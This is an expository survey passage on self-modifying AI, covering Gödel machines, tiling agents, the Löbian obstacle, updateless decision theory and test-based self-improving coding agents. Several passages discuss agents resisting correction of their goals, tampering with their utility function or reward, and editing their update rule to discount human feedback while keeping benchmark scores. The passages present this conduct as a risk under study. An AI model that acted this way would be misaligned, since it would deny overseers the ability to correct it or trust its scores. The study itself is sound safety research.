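Here *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* is the state of the environment, *r(τ)* is the reward at step *τ*, and *T* is the last step of the machine's lifetime. The distribution μ describes how the environment responds. It may be unknown, but it belongs to a set the axioms specify. Searching for proofs uses up steps of the machine's lifetime, so the utility already reflects the time the search takes.

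The proof searcher divides its time among programs that write proofs and gives shorter programs a larger share, as Levin search does. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording what the machine's memory currently contains, so they can't write an invalid proof. They can also propose new code, which Schmidhuber calls a switchprog. The machine runs the new code only if it has proved a target theorem about it:

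$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit}(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)\big] > u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit}(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)\big]$$

The switchbit is one bit of the machine's memory. If it is 1 at time $t_1$, the machine switches to the new code, and if it is 0, it keeps running *p*. The symbol ⊕ means the rest of the state stays the same. So the theorem is that the machine's utility is higher if it switches at $t_1$ than if it doesn't.

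The theorem refers to a future moment because checking a proof takes time. If the machine completes a proof at step 5,000 and $t_1$ is 5,200, it checks whether it can still set the bit in time. If it can, it waits and then runs the new code; otherwise, it goes back to searching.

### Comparing a rewrite with further search

A machine that accepted the first provable improvement on its current behaviour could miss a better one it would have found soon afterwards. The target theorem prevents this because its right-hand side covers everything *p* would do if it kept running, including any rewrites it would make later.

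Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 per step while it searches. Rewrite A would earn 2 per step but end the search, for a total of 2,000. If the machine kept searching, it would find rewrite B after another 100 steps and then earn 3 per step, for a total of 100 × 1 + 900 × 3 = 2,800. The target theorem for A, that switching to A now earns more than continuing to search, is false, so a machine whose axioms are true can't prove it. If finding B took 600 steps, continuing would earn only 1,800, and the machine would do better to switch to A.

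Schmidhuber therefore calls every switch globally optimal, but his theorem compares a switch only with waiting for the present searcher to find another one. This is a lower standard than the name suggests. If the searcher would never find another switch, then a switch that raises the reward from 1 to 1.01 per step and deletes the searcher is globally optimal, even if some other program would have earned 3 per step. Bounded optimality is a stricter standard because it compares a program with every other program the hardware can run.

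To prove a target theorem, the machine only needs to show which side is larger, without calculating either. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial problem solver has a very long set-up phase that earns nothing, while pressing a lever repeatedly would earn the maximum reward. A short proof can show that the machine should interrupt the set-up and press the lever. No later rewrite could earn more per step, so waiting for one can only lose reward.

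Most cases have no such ceiling, so the machine has to prove something about what its own searcher would find. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed theorem with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine make any change that provably does no harm.

### What the machine takes on trust

A target theorem takes into account every later rewrite the present one would lead to. Schmidhuber says this collapses all metalevels into one. The machine doesn't need a second procedure to approve its method of approving rewrites, because it can rewrite that method too if it finds a proof.

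This answers part of the regress problem, but the axioms and the initial utility function are still assumed without being tested. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose that, according to the axioms, a certain instruction takes one step when it really takes 50. The machine could then prove that a program that uses this instruction heavily is faster, switch to it, and slow down.

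The machine also judges every rewrite by its current utility function. If the designers of a chess program reward it for capturing pieces, it will accept any new code that provably captures more of them, even if the code loses more games. It could even replace its utility function, but only if that would lead to more captures.

Requiring a proof makes the machine miss many good changes. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will also miss proofs that take too long to find. The initial proof search can be as impractically slow as Levin search. The machine can switch to a faster search, but it must first use the slow one to prove that the switch is an improvement.

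Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either when there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. But engineers regularly adopt changes because they did well in tests. A Gödel machine can also use test results by recording them in its proofs, but it must then prove from the probabilities in its axioms that those results make the change worthwhile. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine drop this requirement and rely on tests alone.

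If a Gödel machine never finds a target theorem, it keeps its initial program permanently. Such a program is reflectively consistent, meaning that it would not choose to replace itself with a different one. The rule "keep whatever procedure you have" is also reflectively consistent, however good or bad the procedure is, so reflective consistency is weak evidence of quality.

### Why a successor's actions are unknown in advance

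Schmidhuber thinks it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the few steps the change takes. But a faster searcher helps mainly by finding later rewrites sooner, which is an advantage only if those rewrites are improvements. The machine can easily prove that each of them will come with a proof that it is an improvement. To conclude that they are improvements, it also has to show that what its axioms prove is true, at least for target theorems.

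Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff study this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released as a draft in 2013. According to MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), a tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. An agent that rewrites itself is a special case, because it builds a successor and then stops running.

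Suppose a program controls a greenhouse, and its goal *G* is that the temperature never rises above 40 degrees. It takes an action only after proving that the action ensures *G*. It is deciding whether to hand control to a faster program that follows the same rule.

The old controller can't approve the new one by checking each of its future actions. With 60 on/off sensors, the new controller could face any of about 10<sup>18</sup> combinations of readings in a single minute. And if the old controller could work out the best response to every combination, it would gain little by building a successor.

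Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, means reasoning about an agent, especially one like oneself, without being able to predict exactly what it will do. The article *Vingean reflection* compares this to the position of the programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. They couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe that it would try to win. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), ask how an agent can reason this way reliably when its future versions are far more intelligent than it is. In the theory of tiling agents, the parent can't predict its successor's exact actions, so it may refer to them only in general statements, such as "for every action *b* that the successor takes".

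### The Löbian obstacle

Let □ mean "the formal system *T* proves that", and suppose that both controllers use *T*. The following argument, which *The Löbian Obstacle and Why You Should Care* also summarises, shows where the old controller gets stuck:

1. The old controller reads the new one's code and proves that, for every action *b*, if the new controller takes *b*, then □(*b* → *G*).
2. To approve the handover, it has to prove that the new controller's actions will ensure *G*.
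3. It therefore needs to get from "*T* proves that *b* ensures *G*" to "*b* ensures *G*". In symbols, it needs □(*b* → *G*) → (*b* → *G*) for every *b*.
4. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this for a particular *b* only if it also proves *b* → *G*.
5. So *T* would have to prove that every possible action keeps the greenhouse below 40 degrees, including turning the heating to full and locking the vents. A sound system can't prove this, because it is false.

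The old controller could approve a successor that can only open vents, because every action available to the successor is safe. But such a successor doesn't need to reason about what is safe. The obstacle arises when the successor could do harm and only its own reasoning prevents the harm.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes related cases in which the second machine takes no action itself. Suppose a machine may take some action only after proving a statement *A*, and it builds an assistant to look for a proof. The assistant reports that it has found one in the same formal system that the first machine uses. This shows that *A* is provable, but the first machine can't infer that *A* is true, so it has to check the proof line by line. If the proof is too long to check, the machine may be able to prove that the proof exists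 and still be unable to act.

Weaver shows that letting the machine also act on a proof of "*A* is provable" is not enough. The machine might prove "either *A* is true or *A* is provable" without proving either half. That proof should also permit the action, but neither rule covers it.

The simplest solution is to let a successor reason but never act. The old controller would stay in charge and use the successor's reasoning to help choose actions, so better permission rules can solve the problem. However, the part of the program that chooses actions can then never change.

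### Ever weaker systems

A system can't prove its own soundness, but it can prove the soundness of a weaker one. Let PA be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. PA+1 is PA plus axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true, PA+2 adds the same for PA+1, and so on. A controller that uses PA+10 can approve a successor that uses PA+9 because it can prove that the successor's proofs are correct.

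The successor can then build one that uses PA+8. Each new controller can prove less than the one before, even though it may be faster. After ten handovers the controller uses plain PA, and it can't approve any further successor of this kind. At one rewrite per second, a controller that started with PA+1,000,000 would reach the same point in less than 12 days. Infinite ordinals don't help either, because every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

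Yudkowsky and Herreshoff look for a sequence of systems that never ends. In one of their constructions, each system PA+*n* contains axioms stating that whatever PA+(*n* + 1) proves is true. This definition is circular because every system refers to the next one. Stiennon reports that Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein proved that exactly one sequence of systems fits the definition.

If every system fully trusts the next one, however, some of what they prove is false. Suppose the goal is for somebody to press a button on some day, and a new agent takes over each morning. Today's agent can press the button or leave it to tomorrow's agent. It can prove that tomorrow's agent will act only on a proof that somebody presses the button, and that such a proof will be available because tomorrow's agent can press the button itself. Today's agent trusts that proof, so it is allowed to leave the button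 alone. Every later agent is allowed to do the same. If they all do, nobody ever presses the button, although each agent has proved that somebody will.

This is the procrastination paradox. The systems need not contradict themselves, because the axioms of arithmetic also fit nonstandard models, which are structures containing extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In such a model somebody does press the button, but the day has one of these extra numbers, so it never arrives. Weaver calls Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor".

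### A countdown from an unknown number

An endless sequence of true systems is possible if each system trusts the next only about certain claims, such as the claim that something never happens. The greenhouse goal is of this kind. Suppose a successor's system falsely proved that an action would keep the temperature below 40 degrees forever. The temperature would then reach 40 at some minute. In an environment that follows known rules, the system could calculate the temperature at that minute and so contradict its own proof. For goals of this kind, the parent therefore needs to prove only that the successor's system is consistent.

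One construction uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, as a source of an unknown number. Number all the possible proofs in ZFC, and let *k* be the number of the first one that derives a contradiction, if there is one. Let PA(0) be PA, and let PA(*m* + 1) be PA with the added statement that PA(*m*) is consistent. System *n* consists of PA and one extra axiom:

*If ZFC has a first contradiction, at number k, then PA(k − n) is consistent.*

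System *n* can prove that system *n* + 1 is consistent by considering both possibilities:

- Suppose ZFC has a contradiction. System *n* can check that none of the first *n* proofs is one, so *k* is greater than *n*. By its axiom, PA(*k* − *n*) is consistent. PA(*k* − *n*) can verify that *k* is the first contradiction, and it states that PA(*k* − *n* − 1) is consistent. It therefore implies the axiom of system *n* + 1, so system *n* + 1 is consistent too.
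- Suppose ZFC has no contradiction. ZFC can prove everything in system *n* + 1, so that system has no contradiction either.

The difference *k* − *n* counts the remaining steps. It drops by one with each generation, but no agent can work out its starting value. If ZFC is consistent, as most mathematicians believe, there is no *k* and the steps never run out. Every system in the sequence includes all of PA, so no later agent uses a system weaker than PA.

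The drawback is that the agents can't pass on goals such as pressing the button someday. No finite calculation could show that such a goal had failed, because somebody could always press the button on a later day.

### One system for every generation

Parametric polymorphism lets all the agents use the same system. It adds a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and the following axiom for every statement φ about κ:

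$$\kappa > 0 \;\to\; \big(\Box\,\varphi(\kappa) \to \varphi(\kappa - 1)\big)$$

If the system proves a statement about κ, an agent may conclude that the statement holds for κ − 1. This rule requires less than full trust in the system, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

Induction on κ shows that the system is sound. When κ is 0, the new axiom has no effect, so everything the system proves is true. When κ is 1, the axiom states that everything the system proves is true for κ = 0, which the first step established. So everything the system proves is also true when κ is 1, and the same argument covers every larger κ.

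The greenhouse controllers also have to change their goal. Each now takes an action only after proving that it keeps the temperature below 40 degrees for the next κ minutes. Suppose the old controller will hand over in one minute. It can prove that the new controller will act only with a proof of safety for κ minutes. By the axiom, it can conclude that the temperature will be safe for κ − 1 minutes after the handover. If it can also prove that the temperature will be safe for the minute before the handover, it has the κ minutes its rule requires. If κ is 0, the old controller has nothing to prove. The new controller can later approve a successor in the same way, and no generation is weaker than the one before.

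Someone outside the system can see that the greenhouse is safe forever, because the argument holds for every value of κ. The controllers can prove only that it is safe for κ minutes. The drawback, according to a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, is that the designer has to divide the goal into single time steps. The comment adds that a stronger version with ordinals allows goals such as doing something eventually, where the agent can put off choosing a deadline. For example, a counter could start at the first infinite ordinal. To lower it, the agent would have to pick a finite number, which would then be its deadline. Even this version can't express some goals, because of the procrastination paradox.

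### Acting on what one may assert

Weaver's solution adds the notion of an assertible statement, one with a perfect rational justification. In his system, an agent may infer "*A* is assertible" from *A*, but not the reverse. The system can prove that everything it proves is assertible, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this because the system never proves that what is assertible is true.

Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that if *A* would permit an action, "*A* is assertible" permits it too. When an assistant reports a proof of *A*, the machine can infer that *A* is assertible and act without checking the proof. The rule also covers "either *A* is true or *A* is provable", because *A* is assertible in both cases. As evidence that the rule is safe, Weaver proves that if the original arithmetic is sound, the system never declares a false statement of arithmetic assertible.

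Successors that act need more than this. Weaver lets the first agent act if it can prove that its goal is assertible $\kappa_1$ times over, meaning that it is assertible that the goal is assertible, and so on. Each later agent needs one level fewer than the agent before it, so the second has to prove this $\kappa_2 = \kappa_1 - 1$ times over. The first agent can then approve the second, because trusting the second agent's proof adds one level.

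No ordinary whole number can be reduced by one forever, so the sequence of κs is nonstandard as well. Weaver suggests thinking of $\kappa_1$ as an unspecified, very large number, and he doubts that the problem has a standard solution as currently posed. His agents also have to reason without assuming that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. None of them proves that its action will achieve the goal, so someone has to decide that a claim many steps removed from the goal is good enough.

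### Changing what counts as trust

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) tries to avoid the problem by changing the logic. The usual proof of Löb's theorem makes three assumptions about knowledge: the agent knows whatever its logic can prove, it knows whatever follows from what it knows, and if it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Most models of agents in game theory and computer science use a logic with these assumptions, and the paper shows that such logics become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. It offers two logics that avoid this inconsistency.

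If any such logic keeps the rule that whatever an agent knows is true, it must weaken at least one of the assumptions. That suits a bounded reasoner, but a parent agent relies on the same assumptions to work out what its successor will do, so with weaker ones it may be able to prove less about the successor.

A designer can avoid the obstacle by making the part of the program that approves changes unmodifiable. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that programs able to modify themselves should accept only modifications that come with proofs, and argues that progress in verification and language models makes this worth reconsidering. A checker outside the modifiable code could confirm that each new version of the greenhouse program keeps the vents unlocked, without proving anything about itself. The program could change freely in every other respect. Its designer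 would have to choose the checker and the properties it enforces, and the program could never improve the checker or those properties.

All these methods also require an environment that the agent can prove useful things about. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extend their results to deterministic environments that are partly unknown, but MIRI describes their extension to probabilities and expected utility as "very crude". MIRI's *New report* (2014) introduces a proof by Nate Soares that certain agents can tile in environments that form causal graphs with a specific structure. In a real greenhouse, sensors break and the weather changes unexpectedly, so the controller could seldom prove that the temperature will never pass 40 degrees, even before it considers a successor.

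A controller that needs only a high probability of success can act in such conditions. Stuart Armstrong observed that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that such agents tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several types of updateless agent. A parent of this type can hand over control if it expects its successor's choices to be at least as good as its own, even though it can't prove that they will be.

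## Changing one's own code without a proof

A program that rewrites itself only after finding a proof will miss most useful rewrites, and a better theorem prover can't fully solve this. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies the limits of verified self-improvement, using programs whose behaviour depends on their own code. Suppose, for example, that a checker could always tell whether a new version of a chess program was an improvement. Someone could then write a version that runs the checker on itself and plays badly if approved but well if rejected, so the checker would be wrong either way.

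This limit applies to checkers that must answer correctly for every possible rewrite. A checker that may answer "unknown" can still approve many good rewrites, but the agent must then decide what to do about the others. It can estimate what a change would achieve, trust the choices it will make later, or run tests.

### Judging a change by one's present goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that can make any change to itself at any time. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use next. Whether this freedom is harmful depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

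Their example is a chess program that plays through a text interface. The designer rewards it for winning, but a bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the program wins 60% of its games, a win is worth 1, and each later game counts 90% as much as the one before. If it keeps its utility function, its expected total is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If it replaces the function, it will have no reason to play well and will win only 5% of its games from the next one onwards.

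| Type of agent | How it evaluates the change | Value of no change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the new utility function | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By the present utility function, assuming it will play as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By the present utility function, allowing for how it will really play | 6 | 1.05 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function to return 1 in every game, because no utility can be higher. The ignorant agent is indifferent to this change, so it might make it by accident or damage its own circuits. The realistic agent does not change its utility function.

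Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will do as well as the original would have, judged by the original utility function. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, and its designers don't have to penalise self-modification. The theorem assumes the agent knows what each modification would do, and that neither its utility nor what it observes depends on the modifications themselves. It covers only situations the agent reaches, so a new policy may contain terrible responses to situations that never arise.

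The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the board software to receive the reward for winning without playing well. The tampering changes what the program observes but not its utility function.

Preserving the original goals can be a problem too. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they wanted the agent to learn its goals gradually, it may rewrite itself to stop learning them. It may also remove any code that makes it explore, because exploration usually lowers expected utility. It may then never correct a false belief like the one in the five-and-ten problem.

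### How small errors compound

A bounded reasoner can't count on starting with an optimal policy. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) ask what happens to the theorem if the agent is slightly suboptimal. They consider four agents. One chooses imperfectly. The other three choose perfectly, but one has a slightly wrong utility function, one has slightly wrong beliefs, and one cares too little about the future.

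The agent receives between 0 and 1 at each step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. With γ = 0.99, it can receive at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100 in total. The table gives upper limits on how much of this total the agent can lose to each fault. The errors in the second column are in different units, so their sizes aren't comparable.

| Fault | Size of the error | Upper limit on the loss | In this case |
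|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | Within ε = 1 of the best total at the start | $\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ at step *t* | 1 at first, 100 from step 460 |
| Wrong utility function | At most ε = 0.01 per step | $\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 2 |
| Wrong beliefs | Probabilities off by at most ε = 0.001 | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ | 18 |
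| Too little concern for the future | Uses 0.98 in place of 0.99 | Depends on both rates | About 42 |

Only the loss from imperfect choice grows with time. Consider a greenhouse controller that earns 1 for each minute at a safe temperature. It hands over to a new version every minute, and the whole series of versions works perfectly for 459 minutes and then never works again. From the first minute, the lost earnings are so distant that they count for only

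$$100 \times 0.99^{459} \approx 0.99$$

The controller is therefore within 1 of the best possible total, so it meets the standard. But it earns nothing from step 460 onwards, so an evaluation starting then will show that it loses everything it could still have earned. Before then, the limit on the loss rises from 2.7 at step 101 to 20 at step 301 and 56 at step 401. An agent that discounts the future more steeply can deteriorate sooner. With γ = 0.9 and the same initial error of 1%, it could lose everything from step 45.

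Agents with wrong goals or beliefs avoid this problem because they still choose perfectly by their own standards, so they wouldn't switch to a successor that was worse by those standards. Their mistakes can be serious, but the option to self-modify doesn't add to them.

Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, not forecasts. The comparison with an agent that can't modify itself also relies on the strong assumption that such an agent chooses afresh at every step and always comes within 1 of the best. A fixed program could contain the same 459-minute countdown. The danger therefore comes from approving a long series of later choices in a single decision, far in advance, whether or not the agent rewrites any code.

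This suggests returning control to the original controller as a partial remedy. If that controller would still choose within 1 of the best in the new situation, returning control to it loses at most 1 and might gain far more. In the example, restoring the original controller every six hours would restart the countdown before it ran out. Telling the agent how large its errors can be is less promising because, as Tětek and colleagues point out, its reasoning about those errors would be subject to the same errors.

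Another possible defence is that the controller has lost almost nothing by its own standard, which gives minute 460 very little weight. This defence is good if the designers discount the future in the same way. If they added the discount only to make planning easier, they will care about minute 460 as much as about the first minute.

### Would policy selection replace itself?

An agent could avoid a long series of replacements if it didn't want to replace itself. Demski asks whether an agent following a rule it picked by policy selection would want to switch to a different one. He sets aside rewrites that only make the code more efficient, and cases where someone offers the agent a large reward for changing itself. He also lets the agent choose one rule at the early stage for a whole sequence of decisions, because after a single decision there would be no later ones for a new rule to make.

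Suppose the early stage has chosen rule R, but handing over to rule S, which needs about as much computing time, would be better by R's standards. R can use the logical inductor's probabilities to predict what S would do, and do that itself. It then gets the benefit of S without being replaced. The argument needs a limit on how long the rules may run, because if S did a lot of computing, the inductor might have no good estimate of its output, in which case R couldn't imitate it. Demski thinks someone could probably prove a result along these lines, but he gives only this sketch.

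Demski worries that the agent is then locked in to its rule. R might be sophisticated enough to search for better rules and copy them, but it might not. An agent that chose its rule in the first 19 of a million steps would get its whole way of thinking about improvements from those 19 steps. Demski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still be reflectively consistent, but he doubts that policy selection can provide this.

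Committing to a policy doesn't have to rule out learning, though. Demski and colleagues give a version of counterfactual mugging with a biased coin, where the predictor asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails. At first the agent knows only that every possible bias was equally likely, but it sees some practice tosses before the real one.

If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the best policy is to estimate the chance of heads from those tosses and pay if it is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the best policy is to ignore them and pay. An updateless agent therefore learns from evidence except where learning would leave it worse off. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, but they don't know how to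 define what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking.

### Trusting choices one can't predict

Demski and colleagues define trust as follows: one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it wouldn't prefer to modify the other. An agent's properties tile if its earlier selves trust its later selves in this sense. Their results concern two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), both due to Wei Dai. UDT 1.0 chooses the response to each observation separately, while UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once.

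For UDT 1.1, the theorem needs only the fairness assumption that a policy's value depends on its outward behaviour and not on whether the agent modified itself to produce that behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy then behaves identically without it and has the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is short because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation and doesn't need to trust any later choice.

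UDT 1.0 leaves later choices open, which gives an agent a new reason to interfere with them. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it gives an 80% chance to pressing red on the other occasion, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2. An agent that could rewrite its other choice would do better by making both choices green.

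One theorem for UDT 1.0 removes such cases by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its separate actions also looks at least as good. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this, because the agent then trusts itself through a "bold and unjustifiable" belief in its own decisions. Their more detailed theorem has five assumptions:

- A self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't force further self-modification.
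- Changing a response is worth exactly as much as doing something that looks the same from outside, given that the agent would have made the new response anyway.
- If the agent leaves a later choice to its own search for the best combination of responses, it expects to do at least as well as if it had picked that combination now.
- The agent is certain that the response it will judge best on its own is also the one that fits best with its other choice.
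- The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 at the later choice, though it needn't know which action this will produce.

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. It may be indifferent, so the theorem doesn't rule out modifications that seem to make no difference. In this proof, unlike the one for UDT 1.1, the agent reasons about a later decision without predicting it.

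The third assumption is the hardest for a bounded reasoner to satisfy. Suppose a chess program has calculated that a certain reply is worth 10, and estimates that its later self will overlook the reply one time in ten and get nothing. Rewriting its later self to make that reply raises the expected value from 9 to 10. The theorem does not cover this program, even though its estimate of its later self is accurate. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move. They call their results sketches and only conjecture that a version exists for agents with limited computing power.

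*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* lets the agent's expectation fall short by some amount ε, and claims to show that the agent then prefers self-modification by at most the same ε. It then considers a bounded rational inductive agent, which tests hypotheses by following their advice, and argues that the agent's average error over many rounds shrinks to zero. The argument still requires either further assumptions about how the agent's choices depend on each other or a rule that the agent must explore.

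Even if the proof is correct, a low average error is a weak safeguard against a permanent change. An agent that badly overrates self-modification in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on makes only seven such errors in the first million rounds, and its average error approaches zero. But it could permanently rewrite itself in any one of those rounds. Demski and colleagues also note that an agent can't learn how good a permanent modification is, because it never sees all the consequences in a finite time.

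Others doubt that updateless agents tile at all. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that such an agent would probably build a successor of a different kind. The theorems don't refute this, because they assume away the coordination failures that would give the agent a reason to do so. Demski adds in *Coherent Care* that UDT's need for fixed starting beliefs is especially awkward if the agent later changes the concepts it uses to describe the world.

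### Replacing the proof with a test

Engineers usually test a code change by running the new version and seeing how it does. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, apply this method to coding agents, which are language models with surrounding code that lets them read, write and run programs. They treat self-improvement as a coding task in which the agent edits its own code. They hope that an agent that gets better at coding will also get better at improving itself.

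The machine keeps an archive of earlier versions. In each round it selects some of them as parents, and each parent produces a modified copy of itself. The machine evaluates the copies on coding tasks, adds the useful ones to the archive and discards the rest. Because it keeps older versions, it can branch off from one of them if the latest version doesn't lead to further improvements.

Selecting a parent is a metalevel choice, because each new copy takes computation to produce and test, and the machine can't try them all. The choice should depend on how good a version's descendants will be, but the obvious rule, favouring versions with high scores, considers only how well the version itself does coding tasks.

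Later in 2025, Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piekos and colleagues introduced the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which tries to measure this directly. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides the search with a measure called clade-level metaproductivity. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, an idea the machine's designers took from the biologist Julian Huxley.

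Suppose version A solves 50 of 100 tasks, and its four modified copies solve 48, 49, 50 and 51. Version B solves only 40, but its copies solve 45, 52, 57 and 60. Choosing by each version's own score would favor A. But the average over each clade, meaning a version and its modified copies, is 49.6 for A and 50.8 for B, so B is the better one to modify again.

The survey describes the measure as an approximation to the Gödel machine that uses an estimate in place of a proof. But a new version has no descendants yet on which to base an estimate, and an old one may have been lucky with its first few.

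*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that if edits are unrestricted, no test of the first step can guarantee anything about later ones. The proof compares two cases with the same language model, starting agent and tests. In both, the starting agent solves one of four tasks and proposes an edit that produces a successor that solves two. The successor then proposes its own edit. In one case, this produces an agent that solves three tasks, while in the other, neither this edit nor any later one changes anything. All measurements up to the first successor are identical, so no rule based on them could distinguish the two cases. Scores could still be a useful guide in practice, where edits are rarely so arbitrary.

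### What the machine may not edit

The Darwin Gödel Machine can edit the agent's code, but not the rules for maintaining the archive and selecting parents. Zhang and colleagues leave that for future work. Keeping the rules fixed stops a version from rewriting the search to favour its own descendants, but it also means that the search procedure can't improve, however good the agents become. The machine has a fixed core, like the agent in Turing reinforcement learning, but it has no regret bound.

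Some later systems have a smaller fixed core. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Gödel Agent (2025) and Hyperagents (2026) can edit the procedure that produces their modifications, and that this has brought gains across several domains. Gödel Agent does this by replacing parts of its own program while it runs. Other successors change how versions learn from one another. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) evolves coding agents by comparing them, and *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share their experience.

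The more of itself a machine can edit, the more depends on its tests, and a benchmark score can mislead in several ways. One is the optimizer's curse. Suppose a search produces 100 versions, each with a 40% chance of solving any given task, and tests each on 60 tasks. The best score will average about 56%, although no version is better than any other. Testing the winner on new tasks would reveal that its score was too high.

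New tasks are less useful for detecting rare failures. If a greenhouse controller fails on 1% of days, it has a 5% chance of completing 300 simulated days without failing. In a thousand greenhouses, the same controller would fail about ten times a day.

More testing doesn't help if the tests measure the wrong thing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* includes a result in which an agent's true performance falls because its score is only a proxy for what its designers want, even though its goals never change. For example, suppose each accepted edit to a coding agent helps its programs pass more checks, raising its test score by one point, but also makes those programs harder to maintain, which no test measures. After 50 edits, the score is 50 points higher, but the programs may be worse than before.

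An edit can also leave an agent's current performance unchanged and matter only when someone later tries to correct the agent. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) lists three parts of an agent where such edits are possible: what it can represent, how it updates, and which further edits it will accept. If a coding agent changed its update rule to give almost no weight to human feedback, it would still solve the same tasks the next day and get the same benchmark score.
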